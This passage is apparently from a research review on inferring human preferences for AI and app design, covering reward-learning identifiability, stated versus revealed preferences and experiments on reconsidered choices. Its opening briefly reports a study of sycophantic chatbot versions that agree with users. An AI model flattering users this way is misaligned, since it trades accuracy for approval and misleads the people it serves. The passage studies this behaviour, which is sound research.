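People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the one without special instructions, perhaps because that version already agreed with users a lot.

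These results do not show that people prefer wrong answers. The policy questions had no agreed answers, and the accuracy tests used different questions, so participants never saw the accurate version give a right answer where another version gave a wrong one. The accurate version may also have had a colder tone, which Naveed and Fain could not separate from its willingness to disagree. In a second study, 198 people used the same versions for feedback on emails they were writing, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions.

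A high rating for a flattering answer may be a mistake, because the rater overestimates the answer's quality, or it may accurately reflect that the rater enjoyed feeling understood. To find out which, a developer could ask for a second rating after the person has seen a fact-check or tried the advice. If the rating falls, the first one was a poor guide to what the person wanted from the answer. If it holds, the person may well value the support, and the developer could try to offer the same warmth in an accurate answer.

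## Choosing by predictive accuracy, and what prediction cannot settle

When two methods give different results about what someone wants, a common way to choose between them is held-out prediction. The analyst sets aside some of the person's choices, uses each method to predict them, and prefers the method that gets more of them right. Li and colleagues judged their methods by how well they predicted each person's answers to new cases. The test takes little effort and usually shows that one method predicts better, and the analyst can run it without first settling what the person really wants.

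### Choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, used this test to compare two ways of telling an AI agent what to do. Each of the 267 American adults in their final sample chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. Participants could look back at their own choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. They then made 13 new choices.

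Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each participant's new choices twice, once from their earlier choices and once from their written instructions. Participants had reason to take both tasks seriously, because their bonus came from a single lottery that either they or one of the agents had picked. They did not know that the new choices would serve as a test, so they had no reason to make those choices match their instructions.

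| Basis of the prediction | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the participant | 65% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| 13 earlier choices, using a standard economic model | 75% |

The economic model summarises each person's attitude to risk in a single number and uses the logit formula for errors. Its score did not differ significantly from the agent's 74%.

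The agent scored 65% without any information about the participant, so most of this accuracy doesn't depend on knowing the individual. The instructions added 6 percentage points and the earlier choices added 9. That 3-point difference is statistically significant but small, less than half a choice out of 13. Still, choices were quick to collect, and two from the harder questions were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Two from easy questions gave only 68%.

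Ellis and Huang think the instructions did worse because people find it hard to put their preferences into words. To test this, they had Claude write instructions from each participant's 13 choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own, and used words such as "expected" and "value" seven times as often. An agent that followed Claude's instructions predicted 73% of the new choices, about as many as the agent that saw the choices themselves. So a written description can contain nearly all the useful information in the choices. But because Claude worked from those choices, its instructions are revealed preferences in written form. The result doesn't show that people would have written equally good instructions with more time or help.

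### Differences between people

Choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, while the two tied for 27%. Much of this variation could be luck, so it may not justify picking a method for each person separately. The two agents disagreed on 25% of questions. Each question had two options, so exactly one agent was right whenever they disagreed, and an overall lead of 3.4 points means that the agent with the choices was right in about 57% of disagreements. A typical participant produced only about three disagreements. If the agent with the choices had the same 57% chance of being right in each disagreement for every participant, chance alone would produce a split of roughly 49%, 29% and 22%, close to the observed split.

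Some of the differences do seem to be real. Suppose someone prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the same as the first with every chance divided by four, so under standard economic theory her preference should not change. Participants had four opportunities to show patterns of this kind. For each pattern a participant showed, accuracy was 4.1 points lower for instructions and 2.6 points lower for choices. Among people who showed none, the two methods did about equally well. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with these patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe.

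Participants also chose which agent should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not significantly above chance. Most (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but they greatly overestimated the difference. If luck largely determined which agent did better over 13 questions, nobody could have reliably picked that agent, so this result is weak evidence against letting people choose their own method.

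The main results were similar when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 replaced Claude, with one exception. GPT predicted only 71% of choices using instructions it had written, but 74% using Claude's, so the weakness was in the instructions GPT wrote.

The researchers also gave each model both sources at once. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT 49%. Ellis and Huang connect this difference to training, because Anthropic trains Claude on written principles while OpenAI relies on human feedback, but they did not test that explanation. If someone gives an agent both kinds of information and they conflict, which one the agent follows may depend on the model.

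### When later choices are the wrong test

Ellis and Huang judged both methods by how well they predicted later choices, so their test assumes that choices are what the methods should measure. This is reasonable for lotteries, where people have little reason to want one thing and pick another. They acknowledge that evaluation gets harder when people give in to temptation or give answers that make them look good, because people's true preferences may then be unclear.

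The woman with the video app is an example. Suppose the operator wants to predict whether she will watch for more than an hour on each of the next 14 evenings, and she does on 13. Her viewing history predicts 13 evenings correctly. Her survey answer, "I want to watch less", wasn't meant as a forecast, but if the operator reads it as one, it predicts only one evening correctly.

A method scores higher on this test if it reproduces a person's mistakes than if it corrects them. If she does something on 20 evenings out of 100 that she would call a mistake on reflection, a perfect measure of her considered judgement would score 80%, and a crude measure of habit could easily score higher. Similarly, when a person switches to the sure $30, a method that predicts the switch gets the point whether it was an error or a real taste for certainty.

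The operator could use a different benchmark, such as what she says the next morning about how she would have liked to spend the evening. Stated preferences would probably predict that better. The choice of test mattered in the same way for Bansal and colleagues' reward models. A fairer test scores each method on both kinds of later data. If one method predicts both kinds better, it is probably the less noisy of the two and the operator can rely on it. If each method is better at predicting its own kind, the two are probably measuring different things.

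Two further checks are useful even when everyone agrees that the target is choice. One is to repeat some of the test questions, because a person's inconsistency limits how accurate any method can be. If she gives her usual answer 85% of the time, even someone who knew her preferences perfectly could predict only 85% of her answers. The other is to measure how often the methods agree. In the lottery study, the agent and the economic model had almost the same accuracy but made different predictions on 20% of the questions. They would have picked different lotteries for people on those questions, and their accuracy scores give no reason to prefer either method.

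### Several sets of preferences can fit the same choices

Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning to try to work out a person's goals from their behaviour, so that a machine can pursue those goals. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists have long done something very similar. Researchers in both fields look for a reward function, which gives a number to each outcome or action, and find that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

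This problem remains even with unlimited data and a correct response model. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward function. They treat the ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision.

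For example, if a reader who never makes mistakes always picks tennis articles over cooking and politics, we can tell that she likes tennis best, but not whether she prefers cooking to politics. This matters only once the site runs out of tennis articles. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) similarly finds that the behaviour of people who are still learning to choose well in general reveals only their preferred action in each situation.

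Random errors can make a person's choices more informative. If the errors follow the logit formula, their frequency shows how much more she values one option than another, whereas perfectly consistent choices show only how she ranks them.

The ambiguity becomes dangerous when conditions change. Suppose that each time the woman opens the app, it shows her either a cooking video or a prank video with equal probability. The operator records only whether she opens the app. Two reward functions fit these records equally well.

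| | Cooking video | Prank video | Average, half cooking | Average, 90% cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function A | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Reward function B | −1 | 3 | 1 | −0.6 |

Both functions make opening the app worth 1 on average, so they predict the same behaviour on every held-out evening. If the operator raises the share of cooking videos to 90%, she will enjoy the app much more if A is correct and stop opening it if B is. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when rewards can depend on how an action turns out, as they do here, data with this ambiguity place no limit on the value of an action whose consequences have changed.

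The operator could resolve this by asking her to choose between a cooking video and a prank video. Skalse and colleagues also prove that when each of two sources resolves some ambiguity that the other does not, using both always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. The operator could also try the new mix on a few users for a week. A test of predictive accuracy is generally most informative when the held-out choices were made under the conditions in which the analyst will use the result.

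### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from errors

So far, the analyst has known how people turn their preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour can reveal without that knowledge. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her reasoning, biases and mistakes. If π is her behaviour, an explanation fits when

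p(R) = π

They also assume that the observer knows π completely, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, every reward function R is compatible with π, because R can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces π.

Suppose the woman could stop watching at 11 pm every night but always carries on. Here are three explanations.

| Explanation | Value of watching | Value of stopping | How she decides | What the app should do |
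|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the better option | Offer more videos |
| She always does the worst thing | −1 | 0 | Picks the worse option | Help her stop |
| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Watches out of a fixed rule | It makes no difference to her |

All three predict that she will watch tonight, so they have the same predictive accuracy. The first two have opposite reward functions and recommend opposite actions. Anyone would reject the second because of a prior belief about people, not because of anything in her viewing data.

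A more plausible explanation also fits. Perhaps stopping is worth 1 to her and watching 0, but temptation adds 2 to the appeal of watching late at night. The operator's real difficulty is choosing between this explanation and the first, and predictive accuracy doesn't help with that either.

Observing more behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Suppose she also sets a one-hour limit every morning and lifts it every night. Under the rational explanation, she values setting limits in the morning and lifting them at night. Under the second, she hates doing both, and under the third, she has one more fixed rule. Even her saying "I want to watch less" is more behaviour that all three explanations can account for.

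*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a simple proof of how badly this can turn out. Imagine two possible people who would leave the same record but need different things from the app. If a procedure picks the first person's best option 60% of the time, it can pick the second person's at most 40% of the time, because the record is the same in both cases. However long the record is, the procedure must be wrong about at least one of them at least half the time. Reliable statements, experiments or well-founded assumptions can distinguish the two people, but someone has to establish that the statements are reliable.

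Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, the shortfall from the best available result. It implies that, without any assumption about the planner, for every course of action an AI could take there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. The AI cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour.

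The explanations all make the same forecast, so the choice between them doesn't matter to an analyst who only wants to forecast behaviour, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know whether people will be better off. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car owners that inferred their preferences from the cars they bought and sold under very high taxes on new cars. The study concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would raise more revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and make most citizens better off. If Denmark made the change, its government could check the first two predictions, but the third also depends on assuming that people's car purchases are a good guide to their welfare. Rawat similarly warns that a reward model's scores do not measure welfare without further assumptions about what the scores represent.

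### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle does not rule out the idea that a woman always does the worst thing, even though the idea seems needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

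Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all the woman's behaviour is a million characters long. Any explanation that fits her behaviour also reproduces it, so it can't be much shorter than a million characters. The rational explanation in the table adds only a few lines to that program. It assigns a value of 1 to whatever the program does and 0 to everything else, then picks the action with the highest value. The other two explanations are just as easy to build, so all three are among the simplest available.

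A sensible explanation would separate her real goals from her mistakes, and it is probably longer because it would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, researchers have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security number, affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If such details add 20,000 characters, Occam's razor favours the empty explanations.

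This step is a conjecture, and it could be wrong because a sensible explanation, though surely complicated, may not be more complicated than the alternatives. If the woman's behaviour does come from goals and biases, the shortest program that reproduces it might work by representing them. The sensible explanation would then be as short as any, and the empty ones would be slightly longer because they would have to contain it.

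Even so, we could reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible explanation and have the planner pick the lowest value instead of the highest. The new explanation fits equally well and is about the same length, but it implies that she wants the opposite. Adding two minus signs that cancel out to a theory in physics would change neither its predictions nor how anyone acts, but an app that acted on the reversed explanation would give her what she least wants.

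### Learning people's errors from tasks with known goals

One reply is to study people's mistakes on tasks where we know their goals. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An AI that assumed he was rational might conclude that he likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. If it had already watched him do tasks where it knew his goal, it could have learned that he underestimates how long things take.

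The researchers tested this idea on simulated people who moved around a grid towards valuable squares. Some were perfectly rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation. The researchers inferred what each one wanted, then measured how much of the possible reward an ideal planner would earn by acting on that inference. They also tested how well each method predicted the simulated people's moves on new grids.

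| How the method models errors | Reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes there are none | 67% | 54–62% |
| Assumes random errors only | 80% | 54–63% |
| Learns them from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 90% | 55–63% |
| Learns them without known rewards, starting from a rational planner | 86% | 56–64% |
| Learns them without known rewards or a starting point | 3% | 62–73% |

The method in the last row predicted behaviour best for every type of simulated person, but it learned almost nothing about what they wanted. It could attribute their moves to any mixture of goals and errors, and the mixture it fitted predicted the moves well but got the goals wrong. Choosing by predictive accuracy would therefore have selected the worst method for helping anybody. The scores somewhat understate predictive accuracy, because several moves are often equally good, but that doesn't explain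 why the best predictor was so little help.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) improved on these results by training a model to go directly from behaviour to rewards, without describing the errors in between. The model earned close to the maximum reward on the same grids. In another test, a simulated robot arm only reached towards an object's intended destination, without ever picking the object up. A second robot trained on the inferred goals covered 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true goals. So irrational behaviour can still be very informative if the model has seen enough examples paired with the right answers.

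Neither team has tested its method on real people, for whom the right answers are harder to get. A father playing chess with his young daughter may be trying to lose, though observers usually assume that a player wants to win. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and stays in against Bob, who has been betting confidently. Her decision is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want Bob's money and think, judging by her cards, that she will win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and think, judging by his confidence, that he has the better hand.

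One could find out by examining how Alice's brain makes the decision. If she calculates the odds from her cards, she wants the money, and if she reads Bob's manner, her goal concerns Bob. But this requires knowing what the processes in her brain represent, which is itself a hard problem.

People may also make different mistakes in different settings, but both methods assume that the errors seen in training will carry over. Shah and colleagues call this a very strong assumption. The operator of the video app could estimate the app's pull by measuring how much longer people watch than they meant to on nights before an early flight, when nearly everyone wants to go to bed on time. That estimate might be too low for ordinary nights, when people don't have a flight to catch.

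### Stating the assumption openly

Even in the early-flight example, we have to assume that people who stay up watching the night before are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption. Behaviour alone cannot supply such assumptions, but Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share many of these assumptions.

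Weak assumptions can be enough to rule out the absurd explanations. In the grid experiment, the methods in the last two rows differ only in whether they start from a rational planner, which amounts to assuming that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. Starting from a rational planner raised the reward earned from 3% to 86%. But that assumption isn't enough in the case of the woman with the videos, because it holds whether she is enjoying herself or giving in to temptation. The operator needs a more specific rule, such as counting decisions made calmly in the morning for more than those made at 11 pm.

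Specific rules are easier to dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem much like the one with the sure $30. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. These judgements also vary between cultures, and the order of the questions can affect how people describe their own values. Armstrong has since argued that choosing among such assumptions requires a theory of human values.

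Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that, when people choose from a continuous range of actions, a tiny error in the assumed response model can produce a very large error in the inferred preferences. An analyst should therefore try several assumptions that reasonable people hold and see whether the recommendation changes. If the operator would offer the woman an optional time limit under all of them, it need not decide whether her late-night viewing is a mistake. If one assumption leads to more videos and another to fewer, the operator needs a reason for choosing between the assumptions, and could begin by asking her which of her choices she regards as mistakes.

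## Letting the person decide which result counts

An analyst with two conflicting results can show both to the person and ask which one she stands by. The operator of the video app could tell the woman that she watches for two hours a night but has said she would like to watch for one, and ask which figure the app should follow. Her answer would be a meta-preference, a preference about which of her preferences, or which method of finding them, should count. Asking her lets her, rather than the operator, decide whether her late-night viewing is a mistake, which viewing data alone cannot show.

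The analyst should obtain the two results separately, then show them to the person side by side and explain how they conflict. The person can change either answer, change both or keep both. She needs the option to keep both because she may have good reasons for each answer, and a form that required consistency would hide those reasons.

### When people break rules they have endorsed

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. Participants first saw general rules, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C". For each rule, they decided whether to have it applied to lotteries they had not seen, with prizes of up to $30, or to choose for themselves. Any of these decisions could determine their pay, so adopting a rule they disliked could cost them money. They then made 33 lottery choices,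 many of a kind known to make people break the rules. Whenever a participant's choices broke a rule she had adopted, she saw both on one screen and could revise either.

People might adopt any rule that a researcher offers them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". On average, about 85% of participants adopted each standard rule and about 10% adopted each opposite. Adopting a rule did not help people follow it. People broke a rule 30% of the time if they had adopted it and 24% of the time if they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

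The table shows what participants did about the conflicts. It leaves out the few cases in which they changed their choices but still broke the rule, or revised both their choices and the rule.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an option you didn't choose should not change your choice | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
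| Choose the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Mixing the same third lottery into both options should not change your choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Replacing a part that both options share should not change your choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Choose the same way when the same question comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
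| All standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the revised choices as closer to what people want, because people made them with more information. If they are right, nearly half of the original violations were mistakes. The conflicts people left alone are harder to interpret. Some participants were probably tired, since the share of conflicts left alone rose from 31% at the first opportunity to revise to 40% at the last, though the increase could be due to chance. Others may have wanted to keep a rule and also make an exception to it, which is not obviously irrational.

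Later work supports a narrower conclusion. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule. Only two standard rules, the one about removing an option and the one against circular choices, led people to change their choices significantly more often than their opposites did. Few people had adopted the opposite rules, so there may have been too little data to show a difference for the other four. Bayle and colleagues then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using the rule about removing an option. The average participant whose choices conflicted with the rule changed them to fit it in 21% of cases, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory data, the figures were 71% and 17%. The effect is real for this rule, but most people in the new sample did not correct their violations.

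Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online study of 500 people gives a further reason for caution, because it suggests that some people may defer to whatever rule they see on the screen. The study used the rule about mixing in a third lottery, the one behind the example of the sure $30. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, whether it was the standard rule or its opposite. With the standard rule, people who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average did each about equally often.

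### One decision shown in two ways

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, avoided showing people any rule. They asked 596 Cornell students hypothetical questions about investing for retirement, presenting the same decisions in several ways. For example, a student might choose between two investment plans drawn as a tree of chances at different ages, then between the same plans drawn as a single list of final chances. The computer later showed both answers together and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. A student who said no could keep either answer, or change her mind and keep both or swap them.

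About half of the pairs that students reviewed were already consistent, so the researchers could see whether people would change their answers merely because somebody asked. The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later changed consistent answers only 1.9% of the time. They made conflicting answers consistent 46% of the time.

Over the two sessions, these students' inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and circular choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. One kind of inconsistency did not decline (13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end). It concerned whether an investor's choices for age 50 should depend on a safe investment she turned down at 35. The researchers think that some students may care about the option they gave up. If so, the procedure can identify preferences that people want to keep as well as mistakes they want to correct.

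When the students revised an answer, 46% said they had made a mistake the first time, but 38% said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues think the questions helped this second group understand their preferences better, but these students could also have constructed their preferences during the session.

Comparing the two sessions partly tests whether students removed their inconsistencies arbitrarily. If they had, their final choices should have matched across sessions no more often than their initial choices did. Initial choices matched 68.1% of the time and final choices 72.2%. Among students who saw the same sums of money both times, the figures were 72.5% and 77.7%. Reconsidering therefore made students' choices slightly more stable, but more than a fifth of their final choices still differed a few weeks later.

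### Choosing between two models of oneself

People in these experiments revised single answers, but in *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked people to compare whole methods. The researchers worked with a service that transports donated food and must balance equity against efficiency when deciding who receives it. Participants compared a model learned from their choices with one built from rules they had written. In the researchers' system, each person's model then votes on her behalf, and the votes together determine the service's policy.

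*WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and that taking part improved procedural fairness. But confidence is weak evidence of accuracy. In Ellis and Huang's lottery study, participants were barely better than chance at picking the AI agent that better predicted their choices. A donor or volunteer might still reasonably prefer a model that does not predict her choices perfectly. If she knows that she favours familiar charities when she decides case by case, she may want her written rules to overrule that habit.

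An analyst can make this comparison easier by showing the person cases where the two models recommend different things, because a list of weights or rules may sound sensible and still lead to decisions she dislikes. The operator of the video app could show the woman what each result would mean for an ordinary Tuesday evening, with the app either running without interruption or closing at ten o'clock.

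### Ranking options without asking for a verdict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a formal alternative that does not ask the person to judge her own choices. They apply one test to all the choice situations that the analyst admits as evidence:

x is better than y for her only if she never chooses y when x is available

Suppose the video app has two versions of the settings screen where it offers her a one-hour limit. The short version shows only "Limit: 60 minutes". The full version adds that her saved videos will stay where they are.

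| Screen | Options | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Short | One-hour limit or no limit | No limit |
| Full | One-hour limit or no limit | One-hour limit |

If the operator counts both choices as evidence, neither setting ranks above the other, because the user chose each one when the other was available. The test may still rule out other options. For example, if, on both screens, she would pick either setting over deleting the app, both settings rank above deletion.

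Suppose the operator asks what she thought the short screen meant, and she says she believed the limit would erase her saved videos, which it would not. The operator can exclude her choice on that screen because it was based on a factual misunderstanding, and the remaining evidence ranks the one-hour limit above no limit.

Excluding evidence can only add rankings. If the operator had excluded the full screen instead, having no limit would have ranked highest. The operator therefore needs a reason for the exclusion that does not depend on which result it prefers. A false belief qualifies because the operator can check it. But the woman who sets a limit in the morning and lifts it at night may understand the facts both times. If the operator admits both choices, the test leaves the options unranked.

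Bernheim and Rangel describe their criterion as the most discerning one that never overrules choice. It prevents analysts from replacing the person's judgement with their own, except by deciding which evidence to admit, but it often gives no answer in the cases where they most need one.

Her own verdict would not settle the conflict if the operator simply added it to the evidence. Suppose she says that her morning choice should count. That would make two choices in favour of the limit and one against, but under the test a single contrary choice is enough to prevent a ranking. Her verdict can settle the conflict only if it overrides her other choices. A rule that lets it override them uses meta-preferences as the criterion, and needs an argument for doing so.

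### Whether there is a consistent chooser to find

Benjamin and colleagues offer one such argument. They assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would want after full deliberation and without errors. Informed-desire theories of well-being share this idea. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this way of thinking presupposes an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, who makes mistakes only because of flaws in the person's psychology. They saw no good reason to believe such an agent exists.

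A cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is at the front. Even if she had perfect information, attention and self-control, the position of the cake could still affect how much she felt like eating it. She would be making no error, and there might be no fact about which dessert she prefers regardless of the display. An economist who said that inattention hides her true preference could therefore be assuming a preference that doesn't exist. Similarly, correcting the woman's belief about her saved videos doesn't guarantee that she will want the same kind of evening at 11 pm as she wanted at breakfast.

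One reply is that the analyst does not need an inner agent. Bernheim defines welfare in terms of choice, not well-being or underlying objectives, and *Behavioral Welfare Economics* argues that this avoids assumptions about people's objectives that may be impossible to verify. To exclude the short settings screen, the analyst needed only evidence that the woman had misunderstood it, not a theory of what she really wanted. The reply works, but it leaves the cafeteria customer's options unranked, so the cafeteria cannot use it to decide where to put the cake.

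The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Benjamin and colleagues quote, gives another defence of talking about inner preferences. He thinks economists can usefully attribute such preferences to a person without supposing that they exist inside her. On his view, they describe what she cares about most, and she can accept or reject the description. The reconsideration procedure fits this view well because it gives her a chance to do so. Hausman also warns that such preferences are of little use if nobody can learn about them from actual behaviour.

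A person's verdict could also have authority even if she had no settled preference before giving it. Someone who compares two jobs and chooses one may not have discovered a preference she already had, but the decision is still hers. On this view, the 38% of revisions that students attributed to a change in what they wanted are not a problem in themselves. It matters more whether the students understood the alternatives and still accepted the result later. Infante and colleagues' objection then counts against describing the verdict as a discovery, but it doesn't show that an analyst should ignore the verdict.

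### The verdict also needs a method

The method the analyst uses to elicit the person's verdict can influence it. If the woman's survey answer conflicts with her viewing, asking her in another survey which one counts may favour the survey. She may tell the operator to enforce a limit because that sounds responsible, then try to lift it the same night. The operator could ask her to settle this new conflict between her verdict and her behaviour, but each new question would raise the same problem.

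It helps a little if the person's decision has real consequences. Nielsen and Rehbeck paid participants according to the rules those participants had adopted, and the operator could let the woman choose which result will apply to her account for the next month. But she would still make that choice at a particular time and in response to a particular question, and either could affect what she chooses.

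Even a single word might affect the person's decision. Students in Benjamin and colleagues' experiment read on a screen that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. The researchers later realised that "but" hints at an error, and recommend "and" instead. They also suspect that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the rules, because a simple rule sounds appealing when nobody mentions the reasons for breaking it.

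Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, redesigned the experiment with these worries in mind. They called the rules "choice assistants", left out the absurd opposites, and had students review together all their choices relating to a rule, including those that followed it. They also used lotteries for which people might have a good reason to break a rule. In one pair, both lotteries gave a 20% chance of €30, but the first gave a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the rule about better chances favours the first. But a single random number decided both outcomes, and for a fifth of the possible numbers the first lottery paid nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who wanted to avoid the regret of missing that €30 could sensibly choose the second.

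The main analysis covers 237 students and four rules, which gives 948 cases. On average, 61% of students adopted a rule at first, ranging from 40% to 83%. In about a quarter of the cases, a student broke a rule and her final decisions had a clear interpretation. The researchers classed about 70% of these violations as intentional, meaning that the student finally rejected the rule and continued to break it. In the other 30%, she accepted the rule and corrected her choices. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's earlier study, by contrast, people changed their choices in 79% of the conflicts they resolved.

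This reversal cannot be attributed to the change of wording alone, because the lotteries and the way of counting also differed. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only people who had adopted a rule and then broken it, whereas Herweg and colleagues also included those who had never adopted it. Herweg and colleagues therefore count a student who rejected a rule at the start and later left everything unchanged as breaking it on purpose, even if she was only tired. Still, two careful versions of the same procedure led to opposite conclusions about whether most violations are mistakes, so an analyst should not rely on a single version.

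The regress has no logical end, but an analyst can check whether it matters in practice. The operator could ask the woman for her verdict in the morning and again in the evening, switch the order of the two results, and repeat the question a few weeks later. If she gives the same verdict each time, another layer of questions is unlikely to change anything. If her verdict depends on the wording or the time of day, it is one more unstable measurement, and the operator should not use it to overrule the others.

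### When to rely on the verdict

A person's verdict deserves the most weight when the decision mainly affects her and she has tried both alternatives. The woman has spent many evenings watching videos, and could try a week with a limit before deciding. The analyst should also check that she understands the conflict. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may leave some violations of a rule uncorrected because the rule is too complicated for them to notice they have broken it. So if she doesn't object to a complicated conflict, that is weak evidence that she accepts it.

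The first session of the retirement experiment took most students more than an hour, and Benjamin and colleagues say the procedure is probably too long for direct use in financial advice. Nielsen and Rehbeck's simpler online version asked people whether they still wanted the rule, and whether they wanted to keep their own choices or have the ones the rule would make. An analyst with one important conflict to resolve could ask similar questions in a few minutes.

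Sometimes nobody can decide which result counts. An economist studying car purchases from forty years ago cannot go back and ask the buyers what they thought at the time. Buyers who are still alive could say which choices they now regret, but they would answer with hindsight and perhaps with different values. Their answers would be more useful for judging how the purchases turned out than for finding out what the buyers wanted then.

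Young children can say what they want, but may be unable to weigh an afternoon of cartoons against its effects on their sleep or schoolwork. If a parent decides which of the child's wishes count, the result is the parent's judgement of the child's interests, not the child's meta-preference. The child's view is still evidence and should count for more as the child becomes able to understand the consequences.

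A company with a billion users could ask a random sample of them which result should count and make the majority's answer the default. If 60% of the sample wanted the app to follow their survey answers, the default would be wrong for the other 40%, so each user would need an easy way to change it. This works only for settings the company can vary by user. If the same policy must apply to everyone, somebody must also decide how to combine people's answers, as *WeBuildAI* did with votes.

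People may also reject every option the analyst offers. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* examines algorithms that assign students to schools, and argues that participation based on individual preferences may hinder social justice. A parent can rank the available schools without getting to say that the nearest one should be better. The American students who would have paid for TikTok to disappear from their campus were in a similar position.

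## What different moral theories ask a method to measure

Sometimes nobody can ask the person which result should count, or her answer depends on how the question is asked. The analyst then needs another reason to measure one thing rather than another, and a moral theory can provide one. If only feelings matter, for example, the operator of the video app should care about how the woman's evenings feel to her. But the theory alone isn't enough to choose a method. Her mood ratings, her thumbs-up and her viewing time could all be evidence of how she feels, and only research can show which is most accurate.

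*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) points out that we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because they could be mistaken. We also can't use a theory of the good life to determine how accurately people answer surveys.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, describes three common kinds of theory about well-being, or what is good for a person in itself. According to mental state theories, people do well when they have certain experiences, such as pleasure. Under preference satisfaction theories, they do well when they get what they prefer. Under objective list theories, they do well when they have goods such as health, education and friendship, whether or not they enjoy or want them. Other moral views are less about well-being than about who is entitled to decide.

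### How often choices and happiness differ

These theories would rarely conflict in practice if people always chose what they expected to make them happiest. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 2,699 people in the United States, including patients in a doctor's waiting room and university students. Most respondents read about imaginary decisions and said which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. The two answers matched 83% of the time on average. The table shows some of the mismatches. The student figures leave out people who expected to be equally happy either way.

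| Decision | Happier with the first, chose the second | Happier with the second, chose the first |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more pay (patients) | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep or more pay (students) | 23% | 1% |
| Short commute or low rent (patients) | 11% | 5% |
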